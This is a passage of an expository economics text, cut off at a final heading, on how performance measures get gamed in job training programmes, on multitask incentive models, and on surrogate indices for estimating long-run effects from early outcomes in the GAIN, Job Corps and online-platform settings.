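Heckman and colleagues ran the same comparisons for gains in employment, which makes 32 in all. In 20 of them, including 15 of the 16 for women, groups with higher scores gained less. Only one result was statistically significant at the 5% level, and there too the groups with higher scores gained less. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 32 comparisons. In 25 of the comparisons, the measure accounted for less than 5% of the variation in gains between groups. Waiting 13 weeks usually made the prediction worse, so the department's later reform may not have helped much.

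The paper concludes that the short-term measures had "essentially a zero correlation" with long-term gains. This summarises the estimates fairly but is a little stronger than the data can support. The gains are estimated so imprecisely that even a perfect measure would have explained only part of their variation, and some of the estimated relationships have very large margins of error. For example, the result for men's employment after 13 weeks is compatible with no relationship or with one twice as strong as the estimate.

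Evidence from other programmes supports the pessimistic reading. Of six similar studies that Heckman and colleagues found, four reached similar conclusions. One of these used the official rankings to sort centres in the Job Corps, a federal programme for young people, into high, medium and low performers. A randomised trial found no systematic difference in how much the three groups helped their students.

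### Does a measure get worse once it earns money?

The JTPA data come from years when centres were already competing for awards, so they cannot show whether the measures were poor from the start or became poor because centres learned to manipulate them.

Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, proposed a test for gaming. Researchers usually can't observe gaming directly, but they may be able to detect its effect on the statistics. Suppose three centres raise their clients' earnings by $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, and place 50%, 60% and 70% of them. The placement rate ranks the centres correctly. Once centres are paid by placement rate, the weakest one starts withholding some unplaced clients from its figures and reports 75%. It now ranks first, though its clients gain no more than before. The test therefore compares the correlation between the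 measure and the true goal before and after the measure is tied to rewards, a step that the earlier version, *A General Test of Gaming* (2004), calls activation. A fall in the correlation suggests gaming.

JTPA suited this test because the department kept changing which measures counted. Courty and Marschke found fairly weak evidence consistent with distortion. But the correlation can also fall without any cheating if the weaker centres respond to the reward by truly catching up with the better ones, because less real variation then remains for the measure to pick up. *Testing for distortions in performance measures* (Sloof and van Praag, 2015) later applied the same test to measures of company profit.

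The department introduced a measure, watched how centres responded, and revised the rules. Centres then found new ways to respond. Courty and Marschke think this cycle is unavoidable because the people who run a programme every day know more about how to influence its figures than the officials who design the measures.

### Two tasks and one measure

Better rules can close particular loopholes, but the *multitask model*, which the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out in 1991, gives a more general reason for caution about strong incentives. AI researchers have since applied the model to the design of reward functions.

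In the simplest case, a worker has one task. She puts in effort a, and the employer sees only a measure equal to a plus random noise. Her pay is a fixed sum plus b for each unit of the measure, so b is the *incentive strength*. Effort costs her a²/2, and she raises it until the cost of one more unit equals the pay for it, which gives a = b. If each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer and nobody minds risk, the best incentive strength is 1, because the worker then receives the full value of what she adds.

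Noise changes this, because a stronger incentive also makes her pay less predictable. Compensating a cautious worker for the uncertainty costs rσ²b²/2, where σ² is the variance of the noise and r is how much she dislikes risk. The surplus, meaning the value of the work minus the costs of effort and risk, is

b − b²/2 − rσ²b²/2,

which is largest at b = 1/(1 + rσ²). If rσ² is 1, the best strength falls from 1 to 0.5.

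Now give the staff of a training centre two tasks. They can put effort a₁ into placing clients, which the employer measures, and effort a₂ into teaching them, which nobody measures. The staff care about their clients, so each unit of either effort gives them satisfaction worth 1, and they would do some of both without any bonus. But the tasks compete for their time and energy. The cost of effort is a₁²/2 + a₂²/2 + k·a₁a₂, where k says how strongly one task makes the other more tiring. With k = 0.5, the staff choose

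a₁ = 2/3 + (4/3)b
a₂ = 2/3 − (2/3)b.

Raising b increases placement effort and takes effort away from teaching, even though nothing in the contract penalises teaching. If the employer values the two kinds of effort at f₁ and f₂ per unit, the surplus is largest at

b = (f₁ − k·f₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²)).

The numerator is the value of extra placement effort minus the value of the teaching it displaces. The denominator includes the cost of risk. In the cases below, placement is always worth 1.

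| Value of teaching (f₂) | Competition between tasks (k) | Cost of risk (rσ²) | Best incentive strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the employer should pay no bonus, even though it measures placement perfectly and the staff bear no risk. Each unit of b adds 4/3 units of placement effort but removes 2/3 of a unit of teaching effort, which is worth twice as much per unit, so the two effects cancel. Measuring placement more precisely wouldn't change this, because precision affects only the denominator.

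One solution is to split the job. Holmström has argued that employers can often give the easily measured tasks to some people, with strong incentives, and the rest to others on fixed pay. A training centre could separate its recruiters from its teachers in this way, but it could not split the decision about how to divide the budget between them.

For decisions like that, *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) suggests hiring a manager who cares more about the badly measured goal than the employer does. The employer can then keep a strong incentive on the well-measured goal and rely on the manager's preferences to protect the other. The caseworkers in Corpus Christi look a bit like this, since their sympathy for the neediest applicants countered the incentive to raise placement rates. Nobody seems to have hired them for that reason, though, and a manager's bias is useful only when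 it offsets the distortion in the measure.

### How far a misaligned measure can go

The economist George Baker showed in 1992 that weak incentives can be best even when the agent does not mind risk and, unlike in the multitask model, tasks do not compete for time. Robert Gibbons later simplified the argument, and his version leads to an exact formula for the loss from rewarding a bad measure.

The agent puts effort a₁ into one task and a₂ into the other, written together as a = (a₁, a₂). Each unit of effort on task i adds fᵢ to welfare and gᵢ to the measure, so welfare is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the measure is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. Effort costs the agent |a|²/2, where |a|² = a₁² + a₂². There is no noise, and effort on one task does not make effort on the other more costly.

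The agent receives b for each unit of the measure and maximises b(g·a) − |a|²/2. The solution is a = b·g, so the direction of effort depends entirely on the measure and b determines only how far the agent goes in that direction. Substituting this into welfare minus the cost of effort gives the surplus,

b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2,

which is largest at b = (f·g)/|g|². The surplus at that point is (f·g)²/(2|g|²).

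If the employer could dictate effort directly, it would choose a = f and obtain a surplus of |f|²/2. The best contract achieves a fraction (f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²) of this surplus, which equals cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. If the measure points in the same direction as welfare, the contract can achieve the full surplus whatever the measure's scale, because a smaller b corrects for larger units. At 45 degrees the best contract achieves half of the surplus, and at 90 degrees it achieves none.

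Suppose placement and teaching are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1), but the measure counts placement double and falls when clients spend time in class, so g = (2, −1). Then f·g = 1 and |g|² = 5, so the best strength is 0.2. The agent then chooses a = (0.4, −0.2). The negative number means that the agent steers clients away from courses they would otherwise have taken. Welfare is 0.2 and the disutility of effort is 0.1, so the surplus is 0.1, while the maximum possible is 1.

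With b = 1, the agent chooses a = (2, −1). Welfare rises to 1, above its level at the best strength, but the effort costs 2.5, so the surplus is −1.5. Most of that effort goes into moving the measure. Because welfare rises, unlike in over-optimisation, an employer who looked only at results could easily conclude that the stronger incentive was working. The surplus falls to zero at b = 0.4, which is only twice the best strength.

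Much of the damage in this example comes from the centres' ability to undermine teaching. If they could neglect courses but not discourage people from taking them, a₂ would stop at zero, and the best strength and the surplus would both rise to 0.5. Forbidding the most harmful responses may therefore be worthwhile even when the measure cannot be improved.

*Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts* (Nuno-Ledesma, 2020), a preliminary paper, tested a version of this model in a laboratory. One group of participants had a measure at an angle of about 17 degrees to the employer's goal, which by the formula could deliver about 91% of the attainable surplus. The other group's measure was at about 71 degrees and could deliver about 11%. Both groups put more effort into whatever their measure counted, as the theory predicts. But when the measure was good and the incentive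 was too weak, participants worked harder than predicted, and the employer's profit fell by less than expected. If this carries over to real workplaces, an incentive that is somewhat too weak reduces the employer's profit by less than the model implies.

The near-zero correlations in JTPA describe which clients gained most, while the angle describes how a centre's efforts affect its score and its clients' earnings. The correlations therefore do not necessarily mean that the angle is 90 degrees, which would make the best incentive strength zero. A measure could be useless for choosing clients and still encourage staff to teach better.

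### Paying for effects instead of levels

The JTPA measures recorded how clients were doing, which economists call an outcome *level*. The programme aimed to produce a causal *effect*, the difference between how clients did and how they would have done without training. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens when a regulator pays for levels or for effects. Its main case is hospitals. New York once published death rates after heart surgery, which gave surgeons a reason to avoid very ill patients, and those patients fared worse as a result.

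Their argument also applies to training centres. Let Y(1) be what a person earns with training and Y(0) what the same person earns without it. Suppose a centre has three applicants, with earnings in thousands of dollars.

| Applicant | Without training, Y(0) | With training, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 | 19 | −1 |
| Ben | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Carla | 3 | 9 | +6 |

The best treatment rule trains Ben and Carla, for a total gain of 10. If the regulator pays for the average earnings of trained clients, the centre trains only Anna, who earns the most afterwards. She loses 1, so the regret is 11. Regret under this reward has no upper limit, because the reward does not use the Y(0) column. If Anna would have earned 200 without training, the centre would still choose her and the regret would be 191.

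If the regulator subtracts Y(0) and pays for the average effect on those trained, the centre has no reason to train anyone it would harm. But paying for an average still encourages the centre to be too selective. It trains only Carla, because adding Ben would lower the average from 6 to 5, and the regret is 4. Wang and colleagues show that regret under this reward never exceeds the total gain available.

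Paying for the sum of the effects instead of their average fixes the problem completely. Ben now adds 4 to the centre's reward and Anna would subtract 1, so the centre trains Ben and Carla and the regret is zero. This works even if the centre has room for only some of the applicants, since it will then choose the ones who gain most. However, large centres earn higher totals than small ones, which is a problem for league tables. Wang and colleagues solve this by reweighting each provider's clients to match a common population.

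Heckman and Smith (2000) report in *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates* that the randomised study of the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) programme found that it lowered young men's earnings in the 18 months after they entered the study. A centre that found jobs for most of its young men could therefore have passed its threshold while leaving them worse off, on average, than they would have been without the programme.

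The department's adjusted thresholds also failed to account for how clients would have done without training. Its regression predicted how a centre's clients would do from the results of other centres, whose clients had also received training. Beating the prediction meant doing better than other centres with similar clients, so many centres would have passed even if none had helped their clients.

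Paying for total effects requires an unbiased estimate of Y(0), the outcome without training, for each kind of client. The regulator only needs to know how similar people do without training, which it may be able to get from surveys or old trials. But the estimate must also account for whatever the centre knows about its applicants. Suppose half the applicants are highly motivated and would earn 10 without training, while the others would earn 2. Training adds 1 for the motivated and 3 for the others. The regulator cannot see motivation, so it uses the average of 6 for everyone. Motivated clients then appear to gain 5 and the others to lose 1, so the centre trains only the motivated, although the others would have gained three times as much.

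Wang and colleagues prove that the regret in such cases is at most 2γ, where γ is the average error in the regulator's estimate of Y(0) caused by information that only the provider has. In the example, γ is 4, so the limit is 8 per applicant, well above the actual regret of 1.5.

They also simulated the rewards using models fitted to two sets of medical data, one on surgery for horses with colic and one from a large stroke trial. With full information, paying for total effects eliminated regret in both, but with poor information it could do worse than paying for average outcomes. In the stroke data, a regulator that paid for total effects but knew nothing about individual patients had a regret of 0.074, about three times the 0.025 from paying for average outcomes. Giving the regulator the patients' age and sex increased the regret to 0.089.

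### The case for paying by results

This evidence does not show that training centres would have done better without measures. Without them, staff may work less hard, or local politicians may push centres to enrol favoured groups. Heckman and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons could not detect a general increase in effort. If the awards had made staff work harder and raised every client's earnings by $100, the groups with high scores would still have gained no more than the groups with low scores. The only direct evidence they found from job programmes was a study in Britain by Simon Burgess and colleagues. It reported higher productivity in small teams but not in large ones, where each person has less influence on the result and more opportunity to rely on colleagues.

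Evidence from other workplaces suggests that rewarding measured performance changes behaviour, and not always for the better. Nuno-Ledesma describes a field experiment by Hong and colleagues in which workers produced more when paid for output, but quality, which was harder to measure, fell. Whether the employer benefited overall depends on how much the lost quality was worth.

The best evidence for these measures comes from a randomised study of a programme that trained welfare recipients in seven states as home health aides. Participants with higher early employment and earnings tended to have larger long-term earnings gains, and most of these relationships were statistically significant. Measures taken three and six months after the programme predicted these gains better than those taken at the end. Heckman and colleagues point out that everyone in this programme received similar training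 for one occupation in high demand. There was therefore little room to replace a useful course with a quick placement, and few graduates would have delayed work to study further. A centre offering many services to many kinds of people has far more ways to raise its score without raising earnings.

This suggests that strong incentives should be reserved for programmes whose measures have been checked against long-term effects, and that weaker ones are safer elsewhere. Heckman and colleagues recommend first running long-term studies to find out which early results predict lasting gains. Economists have since tried this with a training experiment in California.

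## Long-run effects of job training estimated from early employment

Researchers can use a randomised experiment to measure a training programme's lasting effects, but they have to wait years for the outcome. Economists have tried to shorten the wait by combining an experiment's early results to predict the programme's long-run effect. They tested this on a Californian programme whose long-run effect they already knew.

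### California's GAIN experiment

In the 1980s California set up Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) to help people on welfare find work. The research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it in six counties. Riverside became the best known because the programme seemed to raise earnings most there. Riverside's staff urged people to take any job they could find, while other counties put more effort into education and training.

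The Riverside trial had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. Unemployment insurance records show whether each person worked, and how much they earned, in each of the next 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points and quarterly earnings by an average of $249. The effects were large at first and then faded.

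Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, asked whether anyone could have estimated these nine-year effects much sooner. They used only the early quarters of Riverside's outcomes. They also used all nine years of records for 13,725 people from the trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme.

| | Programme or control (W) | Early outcomes (S) | Nine-year outcome (Y) |
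|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | known | known | hidden |
| Alameda, Los Angeles, San Diego | hidden | known | known |

This mimics the situation of a researcher who has a recent experiment and older records, but nobody for whom both W and Y are known. The choice of counties makes the test fairly demanding, because a job someone took in a hurry in Riverside might not last as long as one someone found after a course in Alameda, even if the two look identical in the early records.

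### Building the index

The *surrogate index* is the predicted value of the long-run outcome given the surrogates and background variables, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. Athey and colleagues estimated it in three steps:

1. In the three other counties, regress Y on S and X.
2. Use the resulting coefficients to predict Y for each person in Riverside.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the programme group.

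Suppose there are two surrogates. S₁ is the share of early quarters in which a person worked, and S₂ is her average quarterly earnings in thousands of dollars. In the older records, the regression gives

predicted Y = 0.10 + 0.40·S₁ + 0.05·S₂.

| | S₁ | S₂ | Predicted share of nine years in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme group | 0.45 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| Control group | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

The estimated long-run effect is 0.06, or six percentage points. In a linear model, multiplying the effect on each surrogate by its coefficient and adding the products gives the same answer: 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.06. The coefficients also determine how to weigh early results that conflict. If the programme had raised early employment by the same amount but lowered earnings by 0.4, because people took worse jobs, the estimate would be 0.04 − 0.02, or two points. Without an index, researchers often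 weigh early results informally and tend to play down those that are not statistically significant.

Athey and colleagues used employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each early quarter as surrogates, so six quarters gave them 18. Using many surrogates makes it more likely that they cover every path from the programme to the outcome. For example, smaller school classes might raise adult wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills, and a mathematics test alone would miss the effects through language and social skills.

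### Three assumptions

The estimate equals the true effect if three assumptions hold. The first, *unconfoundedness*, requires that, among people in the experiment with the same background, treatment is unrelated to how they would have done with or without it. Randomisation guarantees this.

*Surrogacy* requires that, within the experiment, W adds no information about Y once S and X are known. This is Prentice's condition from the heart trials, applied to the whole set of surrogates.

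*Comparability* requires that people with the same S and X have the same distribution of long-run outcomes in the experiment and in the older records. Medical researchers had relied on this assumption whenever they applied a known link between surrogate and outcome to a new trial, but Athey and colleagues say those researchers rarely stated it. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) summarizes the last two assumptions as requiring that the relationship between early and late outcomes be the same for treated and untreated people, and the same in old data as in new.

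A researcher with only these two data sets cannot test surrogacy, because W and Y never appear together, or whether S predicts Y equally well in the experiment, because Y is missing there. The researcher can only check that the older records include people whose surrogates and backgrounds resemble those of people in the experiment. GAIN is an exception because Athey and colleagues could check against the outcomes they had set aside.

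### How many early quarters are enough

The table gives their estimates of the nine-year effect on employment, in percentage points. The estimate from the experiment itself is 6.4, with a standard error of 1.2.

| Early quarters used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index (standard error) | Remaining gap between programme and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 (0.3) | 5.2 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 (0.3) | 3.4 |
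| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 (0.5) | 1.8 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 (0.6) | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 (0.7) | −0.4 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 (0.9) | −0.5 |

Assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points from six quarters of data, nearly double the true figure. This method needed more than 25 quarters of data to come within two standard errors of the true effect, while the index needed five. For earnings, the index gave an estimate of $239 from six quarters of data and the other method gave $327, compared with a true effect of $249.

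The last column shows why six quarters were enough, by comparing Riverside's programme and control groups over the full nine years with background and early records held fixed. With one quarter of records, people in the programme still worked 5.2 points more than comparable controls, so most of the effect did not pass through the surrogates. With six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In every row, the index and the remaining gap add up to roughly the true effect. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) finds the same pattern with employment as the only surrogate. Surrogacy fails with two quarters and is not strongly rejected from six onwards. The paper uses the same data, so it adds little evidence about other programmes.

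The exercise was easier than many real applications would be. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which accounted for about 30% of the programme's total effect on employment, so the index had to predict only the rest. The figures imply that it predicted an effect of 5.0 points over the remaining 30 quarters, close to the true effect of 5.3.

A bigger problem is that six quarters look sufficient only in hindsight. The estimate rose from 4.7 to 5.5 to 6.1 between the fourth and sixth quarters, and a researcher working at the time could not have known that it was about to level off. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that researchers have checked against long-run results. If six quarters proved enough for many job programmes, the next study could rely on six quarters too.

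*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) recommends judging indices across a whole population of trials, because an index can be accurate in one trial and inaccurate in the next. Medical researchers judge single surrogates in much the same way. *Many Hands Make Light Work* goes further and estimates the link between early and late outcomes from the average results of past experiments instead of from data on individuals. This requires weaker assumptions, but it takes at least as many experiments as there are early periods, and usually far more. A welfare department will not have that many, though a technology company may.

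### What a false assumption costs

Athey and colleagues derived formulas for the error when an assumption fails. Let ρ(S, X) be the probability that a person in the experiment was treated, given her surrogates and background, and let ρ(X) be the same probability given her background alone. If surrogacy fails but comparability holds, the true effect minus the estimate is

E[ (μ_E(S, 1, X) − μ_E(S, 0, X)) · ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) / (ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))) ].

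Here μ_E(S, 1, X) and μ_E(S, 0, X) are the average long-run outcomes of treated and untreated people in the experiment with the same surrogates and background. Under surrogacy, these averages are equal.

Suppose half the people in an experiment are treated, and the only surrogate is whether someone found work early. The programme raises the share who find work early from 40% to 60%. Treated people then make up 60% of those who found work early and 40% of those who did not, so ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S)) is 0.24 in both groups and the fraction is 0.24/0.25 = 0.96. If the programme also adds five points to long-run employment through skills that the surrogate misses, the estimate is 4.8 points too low. The estimate includes the other 0.2 points because people who found work early are more likely to have been in the programme, so the regression coefficient on early work includes a little of the skills' effect.

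The fraction never averages more than 1, so the error cannot exceed the largest effect the surrogates miss. A researcher who is confident that this effect is at most two points can widen the estimate by two points in each direction.

If comparability fails but surrogacy holds, the true effect minus the estimate is

E[ (μ_E(S, X) − μ_O(S, X)) · (ρ(S, X) − ρ(X)) / (ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))) ],

where μ_E is the index in the experiment and μ_O is the index in the older records. Keep the same programme, and suppose that people who found work early went on to work 50% of the time in the older records but only 40% in the experiment. Those who did not find work early worked 20% of the time in both. The index then estimates 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, while the true effect is 0.2 × 20 = 4. If instead everyone in the experiment had worked ten points less than similar people in the older records, the predictions for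 both groups would have been too high by the same amount, and the errors would have cancelled.

GAIN failed the test of comparability. Among people with the same background and six quarters of early records, employment over the nine years was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than in the other counties, a gap three times its standard error. The gap would bias the estimate only if it differed between people with good and bad early records, and the test cannot distinguish such a gap from a uniform one.

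We can learn very little from the data without some limit on how badly an assumption fails. When Athey and colleagues dropped surrogacy and used only the fact that a person is either in work or not, they could only place the effect in Riverside between −18.6 and +12.4 percentage points. Dropping comparability instead gave a range from −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so we cannot tell from the early results alone whether the programme helped.

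### Narrow intervals around the wrong number

Athey and colleagues report that using six quarters of surrogates cut the standard error of the employment estimate by 35% compared with using the actual nine-year outcomes. (The figures they tabulate imply a slightly larger cut, from at least 1.0 point to 0.6.) Illness, recessions and family events also affect how much a person works over nine years, which makes the comparison between programme and control groups noisier. The surrogate index gives a more precise estimate because it leaves out variation that the early records do not predict, all of which is noise if surrogacy holds.

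Much of this precision comes from the surrogacy assumption rather than the data. With six quarters of surrogates, a researcher who knows that surrogacy holds gets a standard error about a third the size of that obtained by a researcher who has the same data, including long-run outcomes, but does not know this.

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. It doesn't include the error from a false assumption, which a larger sample doesn't reduce. In GAIN, with two quarters of surrogates, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 2.7 to 3.9 points, well below the true 6.4. Adding quarters brought the estimate close to the truth but doubled the standard error.

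*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) measured the problem in an email marketing experiment on 64,000 customers by hiding most of the purchases and predicting them from earlier behaviour. The surrogate index was off by 24.9% on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A diagnostic meant to detect the problem did so in 11% of random splits of the data. The diagnostic works better on very large samples, and it did detect the violation in an advertising experiment with 14 million users. But an experiment the size of GAIN could easily pass such a check and still produce a badly misleading interval.

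Chen's preferred remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses the real outcomes of some participants to correct the predictions for the rest. It requires that real outcomes are already available for some of the experiment's own participants, and that those participants are typical. An online shop can have such outcomes within weeks, but a study of lifetime earnings has to wait much longer.

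### Nine long-running trials

GAIN is a single programme, and its surrogates are early values of the outcome itself. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials in poorer countries, with follow-up of five to 20 years. The trials tested cash transfers to families in Colombia and Mexico, cash grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda, school uniforms and HIV lessons in Kenya, deworming in Kenya, psychotherapy in Pakistan, an anti-poverty package in India and a programme for girls in Bangladesh.

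For each trial, Bernard and colleagues estimated the long-run effect directly, then hid the long-run outcomes and estimated it again with a surrogate index. They built the index from the trial's own control group, which largely removes differences between places as a source of error. The method was therefore more likely to work than it would have been with separate records. They tried five prediction methods, from a regression on a single surrogate to a machine-learning algorithm, each with and without background variables.

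All ten versions of the index underestimated the effect on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations of the outcome. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, so the index typically captured about half of it. With only nine trials, the average error is uncertain, and for several versions it falls just short of statistical significance. Errors were also larger in trials with larger true effects. On average, when the true effect was 0.3 standard deviations larger, the estimate was only 0.09 larger.

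Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the index may omit some surrogates. For example, deworming might raise adult income through both schooling and social skills, so an index that includes only schooling would capture only part of the gain. The second is that the predictions cluster too closely around the average, which would shrink the predicted difference between treated and control groups.

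The evidence for the clustering explanation is weak, and missing surrogates seem a more likely cause. Predictions always vary less than real outcomes because they omit the variation that the surrogates don't explain. In the two-surrogate example above, the index would estimate the programme's effect correctly if surrogacy and comparability held, even if S₁ and S₂ explained only a tenth of the variation in long-run employment.

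Bernard and colleagues found no clear relationship between the accuracy of the predictions and the size of the error in the estimated effects, even though the correlation between predicted and real outcomes ranged from almost zero to 0.92. As in medicine, predicting who will do well is different from predicting a programme's effect. The errors looked smaller for simple programmes, such as a cash grant, than for complex ones, but with only 16 programmes the difference could be due to chance.

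The standard errors averaged 52% of those from the real long-run outcomes, so here too the index gave more precise but less accurate estimates. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating an estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, which is safer for an average over many programmes than for any one of them. The errors of their preferred version averaged −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so if they follow a bell curve, nearly three in ten estimates are too high. Researchers also tend to follow up trials with promising early results that seemed likely to last, which may make the method look better than it would on an ordinary programme.

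### A hidden cause of early and late success

Adding surrogates helps when the programme affects later outcomes through a path that the existing surrogates miss, but it may not help when something unmeasured, such as motivation, affects both early and late outcomes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this confounding can make surrogacy fail even if the programme's whole effect passes through the surrogates.

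Chen gives a simple case. Let U be a person's motivation, which is unrelated to whether she was treated, and let

S = W + U and Y = S + U.

The programme raises S by 1 and, through S alone, raises Y by 1. But among people with the same S, those in the programme are less motivated, because the programme accounts for part of their S. They therefore have lower Y, so W still predicts Y once S is known. The index overestimates the effect because people with high S also tend to be motivated. If half the people are treated and U has a variance of 1, a regression of Y on S gives a slope of 1.8, so the estimated effect is 1.8 instead of 1.

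*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses two kinds of proxy for U to correct for it. The notation here differs slightly from the paper's because W already stands for the action.

- The *outcome-aligned proxy*, V, reflects U but has no other connection with the programme, the surrogates or the other proxy. A test score from before the training is an example.
- The *surrogate-aligned proxy*, Z, also carries information about U, and has no connection with Y once S and U are fixed. An example is a survey after the training about people's confidence in looking for work.

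Adding V to the regression as an ordinary background variable helps only a little, because V is a noisy measure of U. If the noise also has a variance of 1, the estimate falls from 1.8 to 1.67. The role of Z is to reveal how much of V is noise. In the older records, Hung and Chen look for a *bridge function* h(V, S, X) that satisfies

E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(V, S, X) | Z, S, X].

In the example there is no X, and we can try h = a·S + b·V. The difference between Y and h must be uncorrelated with both S and Z. If Z is U plus its own separate noise, these two requirements become

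1.25a + b = 2.25
a + b = 2,

so a = 1 and b = 1, and the bridge function is S + V. The last step is the same as before: compare the average of h in the experiment's treated and control groups. The programme raises S by 1 and does not change V, so the estimate is 1, which is correct.

This replaces the assumption of no hidden common cause with several others. U and the recorded background variables must be the only common causes. Neither proxy can have the connections its definition rules out, and both must vary enough with U to carry the necessary information. The relationship between V and U must be the same in the experiment as in the older records, and so must the relationship of Y to S and U. The programme must still affect Y only through S.

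Hung and Chen tried the method on data from the randomised Job Corps trial. They split the participants at random, hid the long-run outcomes in one half and the treatment in the other, and predicted fourth-year outcomes from earnings and employment in the second and third years. Their proxies were whether participants had a high-school equivalency certificate (V) and whether English was their first language (Z).

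| Effect in year four (standard error) | Trial | Surrogate index | Proximal surrogate index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly earnings | $15.30 (5.49) | $7.05 (3.70) | $16.43 (7.92) |
| Weeks employed, percentage points | 2.9 (1.1) | 0.8 (0.7) | 3.5 (2.0) |

The ordinary index again found less than half of the effect, and adding the two proxies as background variables barely changed it. Hung and Chen think the index fell short because trainees gave up early earnings to study. In the older records, low early earnings are often a sign of low ability, so the index predicts too low an outcome for people who were studying. A hidden common cause can therefore lead to an underestimate as well as the overestimate in Chen's example.

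The proximal estimates are much closer to the trial's, but imprecise. The 95% interval for earnings runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the ordinary index's estimate of $7.05. The proxies are also questionable, because employers can see an equivalency certificate. Having one may therefore help people find early work regardless of their ability, which would violate the method's assumptions.

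Because they had the trial's full data, Hung and Chen could also test surrogacy directly. Among people with the same background and the same earlier earnings and employment, those offered training earned $8.60 a week more in year four. Adjusting for U through the two proxies reduced this gap to roughly zero, which fits a hidden common cause. But the adjusted figure has a standard error of $9.47, so it does not exclude a gap as large as the original one. Job Corps may have taught skills that began to raise earnings in the fourth year. That effect would bypass the surrogates, and neither index could detect it because W and Y never appear in the same records.

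## Online platforms and the user satisfaction they cannot observe

Technology companies have to predict long-run effects from early results far more often than welfare departments do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 randomised tests a year on changes such as new ways of ranking posts. Most tests last two weeks or less, but companies want to know whether people will still be using the service months later.

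Platforms have many early measures, including clicks, comments, visits and time spent. Unlike an early job, which may lead to a later one, a click does not usually cause a user to stay for a year. It is also an unreliable sign that she liked what she saw.

### Many noisy signs of one hidden state

Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, model this situation. A change to the platform, W, shifts something about the user that nobody observes, such as her satisfaction. This hidden mediator, M, affects both the early measures P₁ to P_k and the long-run outcome Y. In the simplest version,

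M = τW + differences between users
P_j = M + E_j
Y = βM + other influences.

Here τ is the effect of the change on satisfaction, β is the effect of satisfaction on the long-run outcome, and E_j is random noise, separate for each measure. The true long-run effect is βτ. As with the surrogate index, the platform's experiment lacks Y and its older records lack W.

In the job training study, the surrogates themselves were supposed to be mediators. In the new model, a change that produces an extra click without affecting satisfaction has no effect on the long-run outcome.

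The surrogacy condition also fails here, even though the whole effect of W passes through M. Suppose a change makes users more satisfied on average, and two users have the same number of clicks but only one received the change. That user is probably more satisfied than the other, because clicks are only a rough measure of satisfaction. W therefore still helps to predict Y once the clicks are known.

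To see how much this matters, suppose the platform regresses Y on all k measures in the older records. Let σ_M² be the variance of satisfaction and σ_E² the variance of the noise in each measure. (Lal and colleagues call the hidden state S, so their formulas have σ_S² where these have σ_M².) The measures are interchangeable, so each gets the same coefficient, α. Regression chooses α so that each measure has the same covariance with the prediction as with Y:

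α(kσ_M² + σ_E²) = βσ_M².

The left side contains kσ_M² because every measure shares the variation in satisfaction with all k measures, including itself. It shares its noise only with itself. Solving for α and adding up the k coefficients gives

kα = β · kσ_M² / (kσ_M² + σ_E²).

The change raises every measure by τ, so the estimated long-run effect is τ · kα. This is the true effect, βτ, multiplied by an *attenuation factor* of kσ_M²/(kσ_M² + σ_E²), which is always below 1. As k grows, the noise averages out and the estimate approaches the true effect. If σ_M² is 1 and σ_E² is 4, the factor is 0.2 with one measure, 0.5 with four and 0.9 with 36.

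Extra measures help only with the hidden state they reflect. Suppose users' amusement and their trust in the site are unrelated and matter equally for the long run (β is 1 for both), but 36 measures reflect amusement and only one reflects trust. A change that raises amusement by 1 and lowers trust by 2 has a true effect of −1. Noise in the measures shrinks the estimated effect through amusement to 0.9 of its true size and the effect through trust to 0.2, so the total estimate is 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.5. Noise alone can therefore give a harmful change a positive score.

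### Ridge regression

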